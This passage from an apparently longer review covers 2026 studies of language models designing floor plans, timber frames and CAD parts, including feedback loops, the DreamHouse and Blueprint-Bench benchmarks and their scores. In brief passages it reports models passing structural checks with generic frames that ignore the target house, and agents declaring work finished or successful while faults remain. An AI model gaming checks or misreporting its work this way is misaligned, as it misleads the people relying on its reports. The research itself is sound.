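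Models can also be better at doing a task than at explaining it. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had models tune two kinds of software. Their changes worked more often than their explanations were right in one task, by 31 percentage points, while in the other their explanations were right more often, by 30 points. FLOORA, the wordless Autodesk model, is the extreme case of skill without explanation.

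### Whether planning rules are a keystone

A bad floor plan is a potemkin, as Mancoridis and colleagues define the term, only if the model has passed a test that no person could pass without understanding design. Reciting planning rules is not such a test. Anyone can learn in an afternoon that corridors are usually 1 to 2 m wide and that every bedroom needs a window, but few of those people could then fit eight dwellings into an irregular outline. Many admirers of *A Pattern Language* have had the same trouble, so a model that can explain good planning but draws a poor plan is failing in a way that people also do.

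Research on skill leads us to expect this. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) describes the standard account, in which experts combine declarative knowledge (facts, rules and strategies) with procedural knowledge of how to carry out a task. A tennis player can learn from instructions how to serve, but needs practice to hit the ball with the right timing. If design works the same way, students should be able to state the rules long before they can draw good plans, and experienced architects should be able to do things they can't fully explain.

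The size of that gap for floor plans is much less clear, because none of the model studies described here measured it in people. Even the architects who corrected plans for the Autodesk team didn't have to fill the same outlines from scratch. A useful comparison would give students, architects and models the same outlines and ask them all to state the rules, judge some plans and draw others.

A test of whether a model has grasped a concept would also have to separate drawing from dictating coordinates, because an architect who let two rooms overlap while dictating a plan would still know what an overlap is.

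The case for a potemkin is stronger for a single simple concept. Someone who can say that no two rooms may share floor space, and can pick out the overlaps in a few drawings, surely understands overlap. If a model passed the same test and then classified two plainly overlapping rooms as separate, that would be a strange mistake for a person to make. An invalid plan isn't enough to show a potemkin, because the model may have miscopied a number or run out of ways to fit the rooms in.

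There is some evidence that models' grasp of space is unstable. In a test by Rodionov and colleagues, swapping the names of furniture misled a model, though someone who understood the question would have ignored the names. But the swap hardly affected the model's answers about angles, so its understanding of position wasn't incoherent in every respect.

Other failures look more like the model losing track of the whole. In one task in the *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026), a model had to divide a shape into regions with given numbers of sides. It reasoned correctly about how many regions there would be and drew acceptable boundaries, but one region had four sides instead of five. Mistakes like this, where each step is sound but the result breaks a rule about the whole, remained common even when models had tools to do the calculations.

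*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes language models that correctly explain how to compare decimals but can't reliably tell whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. It attributes this to the way the models are built, which limits how they represent symbols, learn procedures and carry out reasoning. Even if this explains the errors in arithmetic, such limits can't make valid floor plans impossible, because FLOORA, also a language model, learned to draw them.

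If incoherent concepts were the main problem, training a model to describe, draw and edit plans together should help, because all three tasks would use the same concept of a room. But such training didn't improve the connections between rooms in HouseMind's plans, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

A more direct test would adapt the 2025 study's check for self-contradiction. A model would write a floor plan and a program that tests for overlaps, then judge the plan from its coordinates in a separate conversation. If the program found an overlap and the model identified it too, the model's failure would be in producing the plan. If the model missed the overlap, the next step could be to show it only the two rooms involved, using small round numbers for the coordinates. If it still called the rooms separate after writing a correct program, it would be hard to argue that it understands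 what an overlap is.

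## Whether feedback lets models repair their designs

Feedback helps models repair designs most when a program can find and measure the fault, and much less when the basic arrangement is wrong. If models judge designs better than they produce them, they should be able to improve a bad design by checking it and fixing its faults, but models that check their own drawings sometimes declare them finished while obvious faults remain.

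### Draft, check, report, revise

In a feedback loop, the model writes a draft, something checks it, and the model revises it using a report of the faults. The loop repeats until the draft passes, the attempts run out or the model decides to stop.

A failed repair is easier to interpret when an outside checker finds the fault than when the model checks its own work. A model that criticizes its own plan and still submits a bad one may have missed the fault, or may have found it and been unable to fix it. When a checker names the fault, the model doesn't have to recognize it. If the model understands the report and still can't produce a valid design, the problem lies in generation.

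Some faults are much easier to fix than others. If the core in the 40 by 20 m sample plan overlaps the dwelling next to it, changing two numbers removes the overlap. But if the feedback is that the corridor should be half as wide, a model that changes only the corridor's polygon will leave a strip of 80 square metres uncovered, a tenth of the floor. Correct feedback followed by the obvious repair can therefore make a valid plan invalid.

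Feedback loops also give the model more attempts, which help even without a report. In the Autodesk test, drawing five separate plans roughly doubled Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate on real outlines, so a loop with five drafts would have to do better than that to show that the reports help. In both cases the checker has to choose among the attempts, because models that sorted through their own attempts at word lists usually ended up with worse lists.

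### Timber houses with an outside checker

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are Vision-Language Models from Constructing the Real World?*, ran a large test of this kind of loop. Their benchmark, DreamHouse, comes from Salesforce's AI research group and contains 26,543 computer-generated timber-frame houses in 13 styles, with an average of 673 pieces of timber each. A model gets five pictures of a house and writes a program that builds a frame for it in the 3D software Blender. A checker then runs ten tests:

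| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Load path | Every piece connects to the ground, directly or through other pieces |
| Span | Joists and rafters are no longer than the US residential code allows |
| Spacing | Joists are about 16 or 24 inches apart |
| Timber size | Every piece has a standard cross-section |
| Sagging | Joists sag by no more than about 1/360 of their length |
| Roof coverage | Rafters cover at least 70% of the floor |
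| Roof gaps | No more than 20% of the floor lacks rafters above it |
| Overhang | Long raised beams have a support at least every 3 m |
| Stability | The share of pieces connected to the ground is 100% |
| Both ends | Every rafter and stud connects at its top and bottom |

Only eight of the requirements are separate, because the paper defines the stability test so that it repeats the load-path test, and any roof that passes the gap test also passes the coverage test. None of the tests simulates forces. Two pieces count as connected if the upright boxes around them come within 5 cm, and the box around a sloping rafter contains a lot of empty space. A frame could therefore pass and still be unsafe, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't guarantee a buildable design.

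The reports are specific. One example gives the distance between a post and the edge of the floor as 7 m and the limit as 3 m. Models got these reports under three protocols:

- All at once (Planner-Atomic): the model writes the whole house as one program. If it fails, the model rewrites the program, up to five times.
- Restart (Planner-Reactive): the model again writes one program, but the checker tests the load path and stability after each phase of construction. Any failure means rewriting the whole program, up to ten times.
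- Phase by phase (Planner-Managed): the model builds one phase at a time, such as the foundation or the roof. If a phase fails, the model rewrites only that phase, and everything built before it stays.

The pictures showed either the bare timber frame or the finished exterior, which hides the frame. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 1,200 houses under each combination of protocol and picture, 21,600 tasks in all. These are the percentages of houses that passed the structural tests, and that passed them and also looked enough like the original:

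| Model | Protocol | Frame visible: structure | Frame visible: structure and appearance | Frame hidden: structure | Frame hidden: structure and appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | All at once | 79.2 | 3.5 | 63.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | Restart | 30.2 | 0.3 | 24.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | Phase by phase | 33.3 | 0.8 | 15.7 | 0.3 |
| Claude | All at once | 71.6 | 7.1 | 77.9 | 6.4 |
| Claude | Restart | 42.8 | 0.3 | 49.4 | 1.3 |
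| Claude | Phase by phase | 71.3 | 3.1 | 73.7 | 2.2 |
| Gemini | All at once | 45.4 | 3.1 | 53.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemini | Restart | 50.7 | 1.9 | 37.6 | 1.3 |
| Gemini | Phase by phase | 78.5 | 4.3 | 73.7 | 2.6 |

When the frame was visible, Claude and Gemini each scored about 28 points higher under the phase-by-phase protocol than under the restart protocol. One likely reason is that rewriting a whole program to fix one phase can break phases that already worked. But the phase-by-phase protocol also allowed up to 30 retries in total, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts.

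GPT-5 did best by far when it wrote the whole house at once. Yang and colleagues conclude that the protocol matters more than the model. This is true by a small margin when the frame is visible, but not when it is hidden, where the largest difference between models under one protocol is 58 points and the largest between protocols for one model is 48. Memory may also have affected the results, since Gemini had the full record of its earlier steps when building phase by phase and Claude had only the last five.

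The study doesn't show how much the reports helped. Even the all-at-once scores include retries, and the paper doesn't give pass rates for first attempts or for retries without a report. Even with detailed reports, the best combination of model and protocol failed on a fifth of the houses.

### Sound frames of the wrong house

Most of the houses that passed the structural tests didn't look like the house in the pictures. Yang and colleagues found that models often ignored the pictures and produced a generic, safe frame. The reports covered only structure, so a generic frame was a sensible way to pass, much as a floor cut into parallel strips would pass the Autodesk checker.

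The test of appearance is strict. For each of five views $v$, it compares images of the two frames pixel by pixel and turns the mean squared error into a score:

$$S_v = \max(0,\ 1 - 10 \times \text{MSE}_v)$$

A house must score at least 0.6 to pass. (In one place the paper applies this threshold to the average of the five views, and in another to every view.) Timbers are thin, so a row of studs shifted by one stud's width hardly matches the original, even if the house has the right shape. When the frame is hidden, a model can also lose marks for choosing a different but equally good frame. The 7.1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many houses an architect would accept, although average scores of 0.18 to 0.41 suggest that most were well short of a match.

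Yang and colleagues tried two ways of adding appearance to the feedback. In the first, a model took houses that were structurally sound but looked wrong, saw its version next to the original, and revised it up to ten times. Claude's average score rose from 0.408 to 0.441, GPT-5's from 0.392 to 0.405 and Gemini's from 0.433 to 0.443. By the last attempt, 22% to 32% of the houses no longer passed the structural tests. That is a large loss for such small gains, unless the software goes back to the last sound version, although Yang and colleagues see the result as reassuring.

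In the second, the model saw the comparison after each step of phase-by-phase construction. The percentages below are for visible frames:

| Model | Structure: without comparison | Structure: with comparison | Structure and appearance: without comparison | Structure and appearance: with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.3 | 31.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Claude | 71.3 | 78.0 | 3.1 | 9.4 |
| Gemini | 78.5 | 74.0 | 4.3 | 8.9 |

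Claude's 9.4% is higher than the 7.1% that the paper presents as its best result. But Claude's average appearance score rose by only 0.01, so the pictures seem to have helped a minority of houses a lot and the rest hardly at all. On one set of similar barns, Claude sometimes rebuilt the whole roof, sometimes made small changes, and sometimes went back and forth without improving the design.

### The A-frame and the bridges

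A model can keep receiving feedback without correcting its underlying mistake, as GPT-5 did when building an A-frame, a house whose roof slopes down to the ground and serves as the side walls. All three models built the same A-frame in phases and received a picture of their progress after each step. Gemini started with the overall shape and refined it, while Claude built a sound inner frame and then laid the rafters over it. Both had a valid house by the sixth step. From that step on, GPT-5 kept adding ordinary wall studs around the edge until it ran out of attempts.

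Yang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5 misunderstanding what an A-frame is. The instructions may have contributed, because they told every model to finish the walls before starting the roof and listed studs among the parts of a wall, but Claude and Gemini succeeded with the same instructions. A checker can report that a stud isn't connected at the top, but GPT-5 wouldn't learn from such a report that the house didn't need the studs. The natural response would be to connect the stud or add another.

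Before choosing houses, Yang and colleagues tried bridges. A model saw a picture of a bridge and filled in a short list of values, such as its length, its height and the number of panels in its truss (the framework of triangles that supports it). A program then built the bridge. The models got nearly all the values right on the first try, and the bridges passed all 26 tests and looked the same as the originals. The team dropped the task because a model could do this well by measuring the picture, without understanding why a bridge stands up.

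That makes bridges a poor test of understanding, but the result is still useful for someone who wants a valid design. The models had only a few numbers to choose, and the program handled how the pieces fit together, as a solver or Homemaker's cuts do for floor plans. The models needed no feedback. However, the picture also revealed the answer, which a design brief wouldn't do.

### Plans drawn from photographs

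The models in DreamHouse had a checker to find their mistakes. In Petersson, Backlund and colleagues' *Blueprint-Bench* (2025), agents could look at their own drawings but had to find the mistakes themselves. The benchmark comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The task is to draw floor plans for 50 apartments, using about 20 photographs of each. Walls must be black lines and doors green lines, and every room must be fully enclosed with a red dot in the middle.

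Half of the score depends on which rooms connect. The software divides the number of connections that appear in both plans by the number that appear in either. If the apartment has five connections and the drawing shows four of them plus one that the apartment doesn't have, this half of the score is 4/6, or 0.67. The other half covers the numbers of rooms and doors and similar features, and the shapes of the rooms don't affect the score.

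Most models scored no better than a baseline of typical plans that models had drawn without photographs. Petersson and colleagues suspected that the problem was drawing the plan in a single attempt, because the human they tested had built it up gradually while looking through the photographs. So they tested two agents, Codex with GPT-5 and Claude Code with Claude 4 Opus, that could return to the photographs and revise their drawings. Overall, the agents did no better than models answering once.

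The agents failed in different ways. Codex looked at the photographs, wrote a program that drew the plan, and submitted the plan without looking at it. Claude Code's first drafts were much worse than what Codex produced, but it looked at them, and it often noticed problems and improved the drafts. In the published example, though, it finished by wrongly declaring that every room was fully enclosed.

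A short program could have caught that mistake by starting at each red dot and spreading outwards until it hit a wall or a door. The scoring software does this once the agent has submitted its plan. Claude Code could have written and run such a program, but it only checked the drawing by eye. The program would only have helped fix the drawing's format. To find out whether a door was in the wrong place, the agent would have had to repeat the hard part of the task, working out the apartment's layout from the photographs.

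The researchers also tried using language models to read finished plans as part of the scoring, but abandoned the approach. The models repeatedly treated neighbouring rooms as connected when there was no door between them, and often named the living room as the largest room when it wasn't. A critic that makes these mistakes would miss many of the faults that matter in this task.

Newer models do far better. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026, tests only agents and lets them keep a notepad from one apartment to the next. A score of 0 matches the random baseline and 1 is a perfect plan. Google DeepMind's model report *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), published that month, lists GPT-5.5 as the best of six models, with 0.362. Gemini 4 Carbon has since matched the human score of 0.586. Claude Opus 5.5 has 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra 0.497.

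The tie with people needs careful interpretation because people drew only 12 of the 50 apartments and a mirror image of the right plan gets full marks. In the first version of the benchmark, the human plans had all the connections right but lost marks because the software identified rooms by their size. If the new version also identifies rooms this way, the human score may be too low. Fixed rules, not a model, determine the score, according to *Blueprint-Bench 2*, Epoch AI's page describing the benchmark, so the tie isn't due to a lenient judge.

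We can't tell how much of the improvement comes from checking and revising, because the new version doesn't test single answers. The models themselves have clearly improved. Gemini 3 Flash, which was tested in DreamHouse, is at or below the random baseline here, so the DreamHouse results may also be a poor guide to the best models today.

### What a useful report contains

Several studies from 2026 vary the feedback that models receive. Most concern computer-aided design (CAD), in which a model writes a program that builds a mechanical part. *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (2026) compares reports of measured geometry with reports that also include comments from a critic model that looks at pictures of the part. The strongest models stopped improving after the first round when they received only measurements, but kept improving when they also received comments. Weaker models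 gained more than strong ones from both kinds of report. The critic model gave good ratings to one model's parts even though they failed the geometric checks, so some of the later gains could be only in appearance.

*SceneCritic* (2026), a study of furnished rooms, found a similar split. A rule-based program agreed with people's judgements of layouts substantially better than image-reading models did, but feedback from an image-reading model improved the layouts most. This may be because scoring a room requires weighing all its faults correctly, while feedback can be useful if it points out one fault that the designer is able to fix.

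Reports can also suggest a repair. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a structural engineering system that gives the model each broken limit, the size of the excess and a suggested change. If a beam sags 21% more than it should, the report suggests a deeper beam or a stronger material. This works well for beams because a deeper beam almost always sags less. An overlap between two rooms has no standard fix, since either room could be moved or shrunk, and each change could affect other neighbouring rooms.

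Outside analysis seems most valuable when it supplies facts that the model can't get by looking at its design. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) describes agents that get 21 views of a part and a calculation of how it behaves under load, and can resubmit the part up to ten times. Repeating the loop brought further gains. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues gave agents three extra rounds to inspect and revise furniture and machines, performance rose by only about 2%, much less than when the prompt spelled out the requirements. Those agents could already inspect their work while building it, so the extra rounds gave them little new information.

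Models may also need practice at using feedback. *RA-CAD* (2026) trains a model to run its program, write a critique of the result and then rewrite the program, and rewards all three steps according to the quality of the final part. The system outperformed earlier systems and strong commercial models, but it had been trained on the task as a whole, so its advantage can't be attributed to the critique alone.

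### Faults that survive revision

Feedback works best when a checker can locate the fault and a small change can fix it without disturbing anything else, as with a beam that is too thin or a wall with one wrong coordinate. Faults that involve the whole arrangement are harder to fix, partly because models often respond by rewriting everything. In *Perceive-then-Plan* (2026), a small model trained on the task had to correct a disturbed layout of objects by rewriting it in full. After three rounds, the collisions and other errors were about the same or worse.

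A fault can also remain because the model wrongly treats it as fixed. *BIM-Edit* (2026), a test of editing digital building models, describes agents whose code looked right and whose summaries reported success, although small errors in the relationships between parts had spoiled the geometry. An agent that decides when to stop will stop too early in such cases. *SpatialAct* (2026), in which models find and move misplaced furniture, measures such early stopping separately.

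The most encouraging repairs followed feedback from a skilled human critic. Claude Opus 5.5 made mistakes at the edges of the roof in its first draft of Gallagher's house, then corrected them after Gallagher marked up the drawing. But the roof's overall shape was already right. The models that got the shape wrong had little or no feedback, so the test doesn't show whether an architect's comments could have helped them correct it.
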